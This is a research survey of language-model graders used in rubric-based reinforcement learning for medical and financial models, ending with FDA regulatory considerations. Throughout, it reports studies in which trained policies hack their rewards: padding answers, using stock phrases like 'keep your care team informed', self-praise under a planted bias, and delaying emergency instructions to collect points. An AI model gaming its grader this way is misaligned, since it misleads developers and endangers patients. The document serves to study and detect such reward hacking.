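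Vague wording probably caused much of the disagreement about constraints. Suppose a portfolio may hold at most 30% in one asset, and a trade would raise the holding from 28% to 33%. A model could write that it will "respect all position limits" and appear to account for the constraint, but showing the arithmetic would reveal the breach. The team rewrote the scoring guide to require explicit calculations for the top mark, and GPT-5.5 regraded 120 explanations. The average score for constraint awareness fell by 0.42, and Qwen3 replaced Claude in first place on this quality. Because only one grader used the new guide, the test couldn't show whether agreement improved.

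In medicine, the better-known problem is that policies write too much. Extra text gives an answer more chances to meet a criterion, as the Baichuan team found. *HealthBench Professional*, which tests models on tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, corrects for this with a deduction:

adjusted score = rubric score − 1.47 × (characters above 2,000 ÷ 500)

Length can influence automated grading, so *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, reports a score adjusted for length. For example, a 4,500-character answer with a rubric score of 60 out of 100 loses 7.35 points (1.47 × 5), which leaves about 52.7.

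The deduction is mild enough that padding can still raise the score. If the positive criteria of a rubric add up to 50 points, meeting a 5-point criterion raises the score by 10 out of 100. A policy that is already over the limit gains on average from adding a 500-character paragraph if the paragraph has more than a 15% chance of meeting that criterion. The deduction also applies equally to padded answers and long answers to complicated questions. It doesn't change the scores of answers below 2,000 characters, so it wouldn't help the terse but correct explanations in ValueBlindBench. Researchers have demonstrated this penalty only in finance.

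### Shared ignorance

The hardest errors to find are those the grader would also make. Taking paracetamol every day can strengthen the effect of warfarin, so a patient on warfarin who takes it daily for more than a few days may need extra blood tests. If neither the policy nor the grader has learned this, the policy will recommend daily paracetamol without the tests and the grader will pass the answer. A second grader trained on much the same text will probably pass it too, and the agreement among the three models will look like confirmation that the answer is correct.

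Adding graders helps only with the errors they don't share. Suppose a policy answers 10% of questions wrongly. Half of these errors come from a gap that every available grader also has, and each grader independently misses 20% of the other half. A single grader then passes wrong answers to 6% of the questions, 5% from the shared gap and 1% from the errors it misses independently. A majority vote of three graders lowers this to 5.5% and a vote of nine to 5.1%, but adding more such graders can't bring it below 5%.

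The measured gains from voting are similarly small. Ghafouri's six graders combined separated faulty from correct runs by 85 percentage points, compared with 81 for the best single grader, because their errors largely overlapped. Philipp and colleagues searched for the combination of graders that best matched their physicians, and the best one, a group of five, had a kappa of 0.695, compared with 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone. Errors can overlap because models lack the same knowledge, but also because they make the same careless mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* lists shared weaknesses between graders and the models they grade as a risk. It also lists combining several graders as a way to reduce bias, which can work when only one grader has the bias.

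Finance provides the most direct evidence that gaps in a grader's knowledge matter. In the experiment by Krumdick and colleagues, the expert references helped so much because they contained knowledge that the graders lacked. The hospital record also filled a gap for Ghafouri's graders, whose detection of misreported values rose by 64 percentage points when they were given the record. But a patient's record doesn't supply general knowledge, such as how paracetamol affects warfarin. For that, the grader needs a guideline, a textbook or an expert.

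A grader also looks better the more closely it resembles the policy, because models with the same gaps in knowledge disagree less. Training can make this worse by moving the policy towards whatever the grader accepts. Comparing the grader with other models won't reveal the problem if they share the same gap. Planted errors can reveal it, but only if the person who plants them knows something the models don't.

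## What an imperfect grader does to the model it trains

A grader that gets one verdict in five wrong may train a model almost as well as a perfect grader would, or it may teach the model a bad habit. The result depends less on the number of errors than on whether they keep favouring the same kind of answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a grader's score as a sum:

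score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise in a grader's scores is random, but bias depends on some feature of the answer, such as a stock phrase, so the same error recurs whenever the policy's answer has that feature.

Suppose a criterion for the warfarin question asks whether the answer tells the patient to inform the clinic, and a grader gives the wrong verdict at random 20% of the time. Answers that mention the clinic get the credit 80% of the time, and answers that don't get it 20% of the time. That gap of 60 points is smaller than the 100 a perfect grader would produce, but it still favours the right answers. A bad answer will sometimes beat a good one, but random errors don't consistently favour any particular kind of bad answer, so over thousands of groups they largely cancel out. Plesner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on coding tasks in which random errors in up to 20%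 of the rewards lowered the trained model's score by only about one point.

Suppose another grader's only mistake is accepting "keep your care team informed" as a mention of the clinic. If 2% of the starting policy's answers use that phrase instead of mentioning the clinic, a test on those answers will show 98% agreement with an expert. But the phrase earns full credit every time, so training makes it more common. Once 60% of the answers rely on it, the grader's agreement with the expert falls to 40%.

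Wang and colleagues observed this by planting one bias at a time in a HealthBench grader. The grader added 0.5 to the score of any answer with a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and the team also tracked the score without the bonus. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training on the clean reward. After training with the self-praise bonus, it scored 36.1. The policy began exploiting biases between steps 68 and 460, depending on the bias, but it never learned to exploit a bonus for a particular layout. Features that often appeared in good answers tended to spread sooner. The bonus was probably much larger than most natural biases, so the experiment is better evidence of how a policy learns a bias than of how much harm a typical bias does.

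### A weak grader against a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues studied graders with natural errors. In May 2026 they reported training the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical prompts, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the open model GPT-OSS-120B. They repeated the comparison on about 19,800 science prompts and kept all other training settings the same. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the grader had just begun to mark as met and asked the three models in their reference panel to check them:

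exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the policy newly earns 10 points for recommending paracetamol and 5 for telling the clinic, and all three panel models reject the 5-point credit. The exploitation rate is then 5/15, or 33%. A credit counts as exploitation only if all three models reject it, which is meant to keep the measure conservative.

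| | Medicine, weak grader | Medicine, strong grader | Science, weak grader | Science, strong grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| False passes, as a share of all verdicts | 10.3% | 4.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Exploitation rate during training | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

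The share of new credits that were false could have risen from 39% to 65% without the policy producing more false credits. Suppose 61 of 100 new credits are genuine at first and 39 are false. If the policy runs out of real improvements and later gains only 21 genuine credits and another 39 false ones, the false share is 39/60, or 65%. Scores on HealthBench, which the team did not use for training, are a better guide to whether the policy got worse.

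| Training step | HealthBench score, weak grader | HealthBench score, strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 50 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

With the weak grader, the score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain (a quarter, according to the paper's text), while the training reward kept rising. The policy still finished well above its starting point. In larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

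The panel consists of language models, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with medical experts on about 3,200 verdicts. Measured against the experts, the strong grader (macro F1 of 0.802) was as good as the panel's members (0.797 to 0.809), and the weak grader (0.763) was only about four points worse. But these verdicts were on answers by older GPT-4 models, which had not been trained to satisfy either grader.

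The team collected 53,447 false credits from the four runs and used language models to sort them into three types. The examples here illustrate each type with the warfarin question.

| Type of failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The grader accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion requires paracetamol and a maximum dose, but the answer names only the drug |
| The grader treats something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | The criterion requires a warning that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding, but the answer only calls paracetamol "preferable" |
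| The grader accepts the right topic instead of the exact claim | 29.4% | The criterion requires telling the warfarin clinic, but the answer recommends "regular follow-up" |

The weak grader gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the proportion of each type of failure was nearly the same for both graders and throughout training. Developers could prevent many failures of the first type by splitting compound criteria, as PRBench's rules for writing rubrics already require.

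Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without consulting a panel. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the team measures how probable those answers are for the same policy without the rubric. As the policy learns what the rubric rewards, the probabilities with and without the rubric move closer together. With the weak graders, this convergence stalled or reversed in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training reward did not signal this. The method can show that a policy has stopped learning the rubric, but not whether the rubric is good.

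### When the rubric itself is the problem

Problems remained even when the medical policy was trained with the strong grader. When the panel of three models compared this policy with the original model using the rubric, it favoured the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the panel favoured the original model on 78.4% of prompts. It also rated both models' answers from 1 to 7.

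| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that rubrics mostly list things to include. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight rewarded including some content or style, and only 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or avoiding a fault. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The policy met far more of the criteria that ask for content, but slightly fewer of those about errors or faults.

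Longer answers also have more room for mistakes. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, an answer with 10 claims has a 40% chance of containing at least one false claim, and one with 30 claims has a 79% chance. If a rubric rewards the 20 extra facts and has only one small criterion for accuracy, the policy can score higher with the longer answer even though it is more likely to contain an error. HuatuoGPT-3's ablation, in which rubric grades alone barely improved the harder exam score, is consistent with this.

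The 78.4% figure warrants some caution. The judges in the comparison without a rubric had instructions to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors. Those instructions seem reasonable for medicine, but they bias the result against the trained policy, and no clinicians made the same comparison. The overall rating also fell by only 0.24 on HealthBench questions, compared with 1.02 on the team's own prompts. However, the rating for factual correctness fell on both sets, which is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste.

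In a comparison of all the runs, the overall rating of the medical answers fell less after training with the strong grader (0.95 points) than with the weak one (2.26 points).

### Cheap graders that trained good models

In September 2026, Plesner and colleagues reached a more encouraging conclusion. They screened 52 models as graders and selected 12 to train Qwen3 models on HealthBench and on the finance and law tasks in PRBench. They used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 as references to measure each grader's agreement and to score the trained policies, but not to provide rewards. The table shows results for some of the graders on the hard HealthBench tasks, with an 8-billion-parameter policy.

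| Grader used in training | Agreement with the references | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.20 | 78% | 0.32 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.29 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 81% | 0.28 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 |
| No training | – | 0.16 |

Graders' agreement with the references identified LFM2 as a poor choice but did not reliably rank the others. Qwen3 Next 80B agreed with the references 16 points less often than GPT-OSS-20B, yet the policy trained with Qwen did about as well. Across medicine, finance and law, policies trained with Gemma 4 26B scored on average one point out of 100 below those trained with the best grader tested. Training with Gemma captured 95% of the available improvement (94% to 95% in finance alone), and grading cost about 1% of what it would have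 with the reference models.

The team chose Gemma 4 26B after seeing how well the policies trained with it performed. A developer starting a new project would not have those results, but could instead pick the cheapest grader with at least 80% agreement, or the cheapest one available if none reaches 80%. This rule captured 82% of the improvement overall, but only 46% on the full mix of HealthBench tasks.

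Training with some graders made the policy worse. With LFM2 as the grader, the smallest policy, which has 1.7 billion parameters, learned to write answers of about one token. On the mixed HealthBench tasks, 7 of the 11 graders tested with that policy left it worse than before training. Qwen3 8B severely degraded policies of every size despite its 77% agreement, and Plesner and colleagues could not find the cause.

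### How far the two studies agree

The published error rates don't support the obvious explanation for the different conclusions, that GPT-4o-mini was a worse grader than Gemma 4 26B. GPT-4o-mini agreed with its reference panel on 82.9% of medical verdicts, while Gemma agreed with its references on 79%. Gemma's precision and recall imply that about 11% of its verdicts were false passes, close to GPT-4o-mini's 10.3%. The figures are not strictly comparable because the answers and rubrics differed, but neither grader looks clearly more accurate.

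The length of training probably matters more. Plesner and colleagues trained for about 100 steps on HealthBench and 50 on PRBench, while Mahmoud and colleagues trained for about 475. In the longer study, the models trained with weak and strong graders had the same HealthBench score after 50 steps and were only one point apart after 100, but the gap reached four points by step 450. If Mahmoud and colleagues had stopped at step 100, they might also have concluded that a weak grader was good enough.

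The two studies also measured different things. A policy can collect many false credits and still improve, so a high exploitation rate can occur alongside a good final score. Even after its decline, the policy trained with the weak grader kept 62% of the HealthBench gain that the strong grader produced. A developer might accept that loss to save money, as long as the false credits don't hide dangerous advice.

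Both teams used frontier models as their reference, but only Mahmoud and colleagues asked them for verdicts without the rubric. Plesner and colleagues' reference models always applied it, so they would miss any decline in a quality the rubric doesn't cover. The PRBench runs show signs that such a decline could have occurred. Answers grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to almost the limit of 5,000, which by the end cut off between 35% and 96% of them. Plesner and colleagues did not test whether the extra text was useful. HealthBench's rubrics may have offered some protection because they include penalties for faults, while every criterion in Mahmoud and colleagues' training rubrics had a positive weight.

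The two studies conflict on GPT-OSS-120B, which was the strong grader in the first but trained one of the weaker finance policies in the second. That policy scored 0.38, compared with 0.45 for one trained with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, even though the larger model agreed with the references more often (90% against 86%). By the end of training, the length limit cut off 96% of the lower-scoring policy's answers, so the limit, rather than the grader, may explain its score. The gap could also be due to chance, because neither team repeated its runs with controlled random seeds. Without such repeats, a difference of a few points between two graders is weak evidence that one is better.

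### Testing financial advice against business results

Every score so far comes from a language model. In finance, past business records allow a different kind of check, which *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* (Ben Shoham, Harsola and colleagues, 2026) used at the accounting software company Intuit. The model being trained, based on Qwen3.5-27B, read a business's recent accounts and recommended one action to increase gross profit. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the advice on ten yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it cited a figure from the accounts and acknowledged the main risk. An eleventh criterion set the score to zero if the advice could seriously harm the business.

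Training raised the model's average grade from 8.46 to 9.51 out of 10, the highest of any model tested. The model was trained on that same grader's scores, so the increase shows only that the training worked as intended. Nobody had followed the advice, so the team could not tell whether it had become any better for a business.

They estimated the effect from what other businesses had done in the past. Suppose the advice is to raise prices. Comparing businesses that raised prices with those that didn't could be misleading, because the first group may have been in growing markets and would have earned more anyway. The team therefore trained one model to predict a business's profit growth with and without the action, and another to predict how likely a business with such accounts was to take it. For a business that did take the action, the estimate is:

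effect = (predicted growth with the action − predicted growth without it) + (actual growth − predicted growth with the action) ÷ probability of taking the action

Suppose the first model predicts growth of 8% with a price rise and 5% without one. The business raises its prices, which only a quarter of similar businesses would have done, and grows by 10%. The estimated effect is 3 + 2/0.25 = 11 percentage points. Dividing by the probability gives more weight to businesses that took an action few similar businesses took, because the data contain few such cases. For a business that did not raise its prices, the formula makes the matching correction to the prediction without a price rise. Each estimate is very noisy, but the average over many businesses is sound if either model is correct, a property statisticians call double robustness.

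For each action, the team averaged these estimates within groups of businesses that had similar probabilities of taking it. Another language model then matched each new piece of advice to one of 60 standard actions, and the advice received the average for that action and group of businesses.

| Model giving the advice | Grader's score | Estimated effect on yearly profit growth | Advice with a negative estimated effect |
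|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B after training | 9.51 | +0.0228 | 15.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.46 | +0.0170 | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.37 | +0.0104 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.95 | +0.0082 | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.71 | +0.0028 | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.98 | −0.0025 | 36.2% |

An effect of 0.0228 is about 2.3 percentage points of growth. Training improved the estimate by about a third, which is evidence that the policy learned more than how to score well with its grader. But the policy already had more than half of its lead over Claude Opus 4.6 before training. The untrained model ranked last by the grader's scores and second in the audit. Among the five models that had not trained on this reward, the grader and the audit put only 4 of the 10 pairs in the same order, slightly fewer than the 5 expected by chance. The grader's scores seem to have depended mainly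 on how well the advice was written.

The audit can correct only for differences visible in the accounts, so it would miss a rival's closure that both led a business to raise its prices and increased its profit. It accounts for the type of action but not the details, so raising prices by 2% and by 40% could get the same estimate. It also excludes advice that matches none of the 60 actions. The published margins of error cover variation in the models' advice but not errors in the estimated effects. For these reasons, Ben Shoham and colleagues treat the audit as a complement to the grader's scores, not as proof that businesses would earn more.

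### Finding the flaw before training

A developer would rather find a grader's weaknesses before paying for a training run. Testing which bad answers the grader accepts isn't enough, because the policy may never write them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two rates into a measure they call exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers that show the flaw × share of those that the grader accepts

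With 256 answers per step, a flaw that appears in 4% of answers and that the grader misses 30% of the time produces about 3.1 false rewards per step. A flaw that appears in 0.3% of answers and that the grader misses 90% of the time produces about 0.7. The first flaw should spread sooner, even though the grader catches it far more often.

The team tested this with a small model learning mathematics and 14 known types of empty answer, such as a bare claim to be correct. Only 19 of 174,760 ordinary answers were of these types, too few to study, so the team first fine-tuned the model to write them at controlled rates. The model went on to exploit a flaw in the grader in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first flaw to spread had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-pass rate in only 6.

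The grader's general accuracy poorly predicted whether the policy would exploit it. Of two related graders, one was 97.9% accurate and the other 93.3%, yet on hard problems the policy exploited the more accurate grader in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. The policy exploited the graders only on hard problems, where correct answers are rare, so a single false pass stands out from its group and gets a large advantage.

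Exposure describes the starting policy, so it can predict only so far into training. In three of four runs designed to test exposure against the false-pass rate, the model later switched from the first flaw to a second that the grader accepted more often. In the two runs where Lyu and colleagues blocked the first flaw in advance, another flaw took over, and exploitation began only 10 to 20 steps later. A developer would therefore need to repeat the audit during training.

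Nobody appears to have tried this in medicine or finance, but a developer could start with the failures that Mahmoud and colleagues catalogued. The developer could count how often the starting policy recommends vague "follow-up" instead of the specific step a criterion requires, and how often the grader accepts it. The main difficulty is that a medical policy can be wrong in far more than 14 ways.

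### Repairing the reward

One remedy for rubrics that reward content too generously is to penalize false statements. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives each criterion 1 point if the answer covers it correctly, 0 if the content is missing and −1 if it is wrong. Suppose one answer gets two of three criteria right and makes a false claim about the third, while another gets one right and omits the other two. Yes-or-no grading scores them 0.67 and 0.33. The three-way scale gives both 0.33, so the model gains nothing by guessing.

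They also changed how they wrote the rubrics. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each proposed 20 to 30 criteria per question, and a fourth model kept only those that all three had proposed in some form. Two medical experts, who did not know where the criteria came from, judged 99.3% of the resulting criteria clinically relevant, compared with about 86% for rubrics from a single model. Finally, when every answer in a group earned the same reward, a separate judge compared pairs of the answers in both orders, and its preference counted only if it was the same both times. The team added the changes one at a time while training a model with 4 billion parameters.

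| Training method | HealthBench Hard | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 87.3 |
| Best single-model rubrics | 26.0 | 82.3 |
| Consensus rubrics | 32.7 | 45.3 |
| Consensus rubrics and three-way scale | 36.4 | 44.4 |
| Full method, with pairwise comparisons | 39.0 | 74.7 |

The medical gains are large, but consensus rubrics almost halved the score on a general test of following instructions. The pairwise comparisons apparently recovered most of that loss, yet they affected only 90 of roughly 15,500 groups, and it is hard to see how so few could add 30 points. Each method was trained only once, so chance may explain much of the increase. If so, it could also explain some of the smaller medical gains. Requiring consensus also discards good criteria that only one model generated and keeps mistakes that all three share.

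Another approach adds a reward that doesn't depend on a language model's opinion. Tanna and Jindal (2026), in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, used the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large vocabulary that gives synonyms the same code but heparin and warfarin different ones. Software extracts the codes from the policy's answer and from the reference answer and measures the overlap:

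overlap = 2 × shared codes ÷ (codes in the answer + codes in the reference)

The total reward combined a language model's grade (60%), overlap (30%) and a measure that discourages padding and repetition (10%). Adding overlap to the other two raised the share of exact matches on medical exam questions from 66.7% to 70.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. A score for shared words rose from 0.162 to 0.202.

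The comparison may make the vocabulary-based reward look better than it is. The published formula for the language model's grade rewards the grader's certainty, so an answer that the grader is sure deserves 0 out of 5 would get full marks. Adding almost any sensible second reward might improve on that formula. A 7-billion-parameter policy also collapsed under the combined reward. Tanna and Jindal did not test whether a policy could exploit the concept overlap, but it looks possible, since "take paracetamol, not ibuprofen" and "take ibuprofen, not paracetamol" contain the same concepts.

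Some problems would remain even if the grader made no errors. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a medical model on simulated patients and scored each decision with exact rules instead of a language model. The model could ask about symptoms and test results before choosing an action. Each question lowered the reward by 0.03, so a decision worth 0.90 scored 0.81 after three questions. When the reward depended only on the final decision and the penalty for questions, training often raised the average reward by making the model commit too early. Few of the simulated patients were in danger, so a quick, moderate decision usually scored well. In one high-risk case of abdominal pain, the best strategy was to request four findings before starting emergency treatment, but the trained model decided after one.

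The remedy was an extra reward for each question that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. Suppose a dangerous cause and a harmless one are equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If a test result makes one of them 90% likely, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, and the model gets credit for the 0.53-bit reduction. Repeating the question earns nothing. In three training runs on the diagnostic task, this reward improved the average result on new cases and avoided the collapse on high-risk cases that occurred without it. But only 2 of the 60 test cases were high-risk, so the evidence on those patients is very thin.

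The extra reward also has to be sized carefully, because the model asked too few questions when the reward was too small and too many when it was too large. Murphy and Saenz could calculate the uncertainty exactly because they had built the simulation. In a real consultation, a grader would have to estimate how much each question revealed, and the model being trained could learn to exploit those estimates too.

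## What medical regulators and financial supervisors expect

Medical and financial rules mostly govern the product that reaches a patient or customer, or the institution that uses it. A grader that only supplies rewards during training is neither, though its verdicts shape the trained model's weights. The developer may have switched the grader off by the time a hospital or bank installs the model. A regulator who wants to examine the grader therefore has to do so indirectly, through the developer's design records, evidence that the finished product works, controls on later changes, or the hospital's or bank's checks on its supplier.

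The texts also differ in how binding they are. A regulation is binding. Guidance describes what an agency considers sound practice, and a company can usually depart from it. A discussion paper or proposal doesn't commit anyone to anything yet, and the clearest statement about language models as graders comes from a document of this kind.

### The FDA's discussion paper

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a device when it serves a medical purpose. On 18 August 2026 it published an exploratory discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't convey what evidence the agency will expect in future applications. It leaves open whether existing law would permit the approaches it discusses. Comments closed on 19 October. The law firm Covington warns in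 *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

In the meantime, there is little precedent to follow. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, cites one that the agency cleared in December 2025. That device, UpDoc, has a fixed protocol underlying its conversations.

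The paper places each function of a device on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts, which ranges from offering information without directing the user, to directing the user towards an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. In the examples that Innolitics reports, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising someone with chest pain on whether to go to the emergency department ranks high, even though both only provide information. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make such advice less directive, so a model that has learned to collect rubric points with stock phrases like this would gain nothing from them on this scale.

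Software for patients may also rank higher than software for professionals, because patients are less able to spot a mistake, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). But Covington notes that the paper doesn't specify how much evidence each position on the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes.

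A training grader has no position of its own on this grid because it isn't a function of the device, but the harm its errors can do depends on the policy's position. A grader that misses one wrong statement in twenty matters more if the policy will adjust insulin doses than if it will recommend creams for a rash. It would make sense to require more evidence about the grader in the first case, but the scheme doesn't.

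### Examining a device like a doctor

Older software accepts a limited range of inputs, and a manufacturer can test a representative sample of them. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the FDA doubts this is practical for generative AI, because the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large. The FDA's discussion paper instead borrows from how doctors are evaluated. A device would first be tested on benchmarks covering safety, clinical skill, performance across different patients and, for software agents, multi-step tasks. It would then go through clinical confirmation, which could mean running it on past patients' data, running it silently alongside real care, testing it with actors playing patients, having clinicians judge real cases, or conducting a prospective study.

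All of this testing evaluates the device as patients or clinicians will use it, "not the foundation model standing alone". A high kappa between the training grader and a panel of physicians would therefore be weak evidence that the device is safe, though it might help explain how the developer built the device.

Testing a product can expose a grader's mistakes even if the testers don't know a grader was used. One proposed benchmark measures how quickly a device recognizes an emergency as a conversation develops. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes a consultation model whose reward was the sum of its rubric items. The model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and to recover the lost points with extra advice. By physicians' criteria that weren't used in training, its answers became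 less appropriate than the untrained model's. A benchmark that times the instruction should detect this delay. Unless someone had thought to test for it, the benchmark would not detect the error in an earlier example, where the grader accepted the vague "keep your care team informed" as advice to tell the warfarin clinic.

The benchmarks also need adjudicators to judge the answers, and the paper's expectation is that they would be independent of both the sponsor (the company seeking authorization) and the developer of the underlying model. Innolitics quotes the paper as saying that these expectations "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM." Innolitics, which sells work on such graders, takes this to mean that they are admissible if independent and qualified. But the sentence only extends the independence condition from human adjudicators to LLMs, and doesn't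 specify how accurate an LLM would have to be. The paper includes a separate question about how the FDA should evaluate a "machine-based supervisory agent" that monitors a device after its release.

Independence from the sponsor and the developer of the underlying model may not be enough, and the adjudicator ought to be independent of the training loop too. Suppose a company builds its warfarin assistant on an open Qwen model and uses GPT-4.1 as the training grader. GPT-4.1 comes from neither the sponsor nor Qwen's developer, so it could arguably serve as an independent adjudicator. But the assistant was trained throughout to produce answers that GPT-4.1 accepts.

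The choice of grader can greatly change the measured result. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an experiment with a prompt meant to make medical models less overconfident. Unsafe overconfidence fell by 24.7 percentage points according to one grader, but by 13.1 according to a grader from another model family. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model, which a developer who looked only at the first grader's safety score would have missed.

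For questions with no single correct answer, the paper suggests comparing the device with either a panel of clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care or "a median clinician in practice". Where doctors often disagree, as they did in HealthBench, a device could do as well as the median clinician and still depart from the panel's consensus fairly often.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, raises what may be the most important objection for models trained on rubrics. Device law already requires a manufacturer to state what the product should do (its design inputs) and to derive acceptance criteria from them, but the discussion paper doesn't explain how to write design inputs for a system with open-ended output. In rubric-based training, the rubric is the nearest thing to a design input, so a company might reuse it as the acceptance test. A policy optimized for that rubric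 would very probably pass, even if it had become worse in ways the rubric doesn't measure, as happened in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues.

The paper also considers whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards, through repeated benchmarking, clinicians' review of samples, and checks for declining performance. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this before but has been reluctant to do it. If it did so now, oversight would probably rely more on graders working as monitors, whose task is harder.

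### Planned changes to a device

A model trained with a grader is easy to retrain, and each retraining changes the device. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new application. The manufacturer can make such a change without applying again if the FDA has authorized a predetermined change control plan that covers it and the manufacturer follows that plan. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely effects. The FDA's 2025 document on how to write these plans is guidance, but an authorized plan limits what the manufacturer may do.

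According to Abou Mrad and colleagues, that guidance calls for justified reference standards and test data that the manufacturer keeps separate from development, but it sets no validation thresholds for language models used as graders. The new discussion paper also does not specify what evidence must support a change that a grader selected.

Suppose the plan for the warfarin assistant allows retraining every three months on new questions. Between two rounds, the company replaces its grader with one that costs a hundredth as much. The device's purpose, interface and training questions stay the same, but the new grader's rewards train the policy slightly differently. If the plan specifies only the data and the final test, it permits this change, and the final test has to catch any errors the new grader misses. A safer plan would name the grader's model and version, its full prompt and the rubric,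 and would treat a change to any of them as a change in method.

Even a small edit to a grader's prompt can change its verdicts. In an audit of three commercial AI scribes that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, changing only the grader's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. In a pediatric study, graders agreed with physicians on a graded scale of safety, but when limited to pass or fail, they passed between 89% and 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. A developer who had validated the graders only on the scale would have learned very little about their pass-or-fail verdicts.

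They propose testing the change separately from the grader. Assessors who took no part in building the grader or choosing the new version, and who don't know which version wrote which answer, would compare the two on sealed cases, using criteria the manufacturer had set in advance. The cases would stay sealed only if their results never guided a revision, because choosing among versions by their scores on the same cases inflates the winning score. If a version passes 70% of 1,000 cases, the standard error is about 1.4 points. A team that tries 20 equally good versions on those cases and keeps the best will see a score roughly 2.7 points too high on average, if the versions' errors are unrelated. In practice the errors would overlap and the inflation would be smaller, but the higher score would still look like an improvement.

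Abou Mrad and colleagues want a further experiment from manufacturers who claim that a grader's labels can replace a clinician's. The manufacturer would train a second model on clinicians' labels, with the same base model, cases, number of labels and computing power. It would then show that the model trained on the grader's labels is not worse by more than a margin clinicians consider acceptable. They found no published study that made this comparison on clinical measures independent of the training grader. They recommend that models trained on a grader's labels remain investigational for high-risk purposes until there is independent evidence from real use.

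The experiment is good but suits some kinds of training much better than others. If a physician needs ten minutes per answer, labelling 2,000 answers takes about 330 hours, which a device company could afford. Those labels would be enough to compare two models trained on a fixed set of preferences. Reinforcement learning at the scale Plesner and colleagues used would go through 2,000 answers in two steps, and in the longer experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the gap between weak and strong graders was still small after a hundred steps. Developers could instead have the same grader apply rubrics from clinicians and rubrics from a model, which would test the criteria but not the grader's verdicts.

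Abou Mrad and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements are proposals and that nobody has established whether they are feasible.

### Software in the quality system

Binding rules already apply to some graders in the US through the quality system that every medical device manufacturer must maintain. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (Suzuki, 2026) cites ISO 13485, an international standard that US regulations incorporate. The standard requires manufacturers to validate software used in the quality system for its intended purpose, and to revalidate it when it changes.

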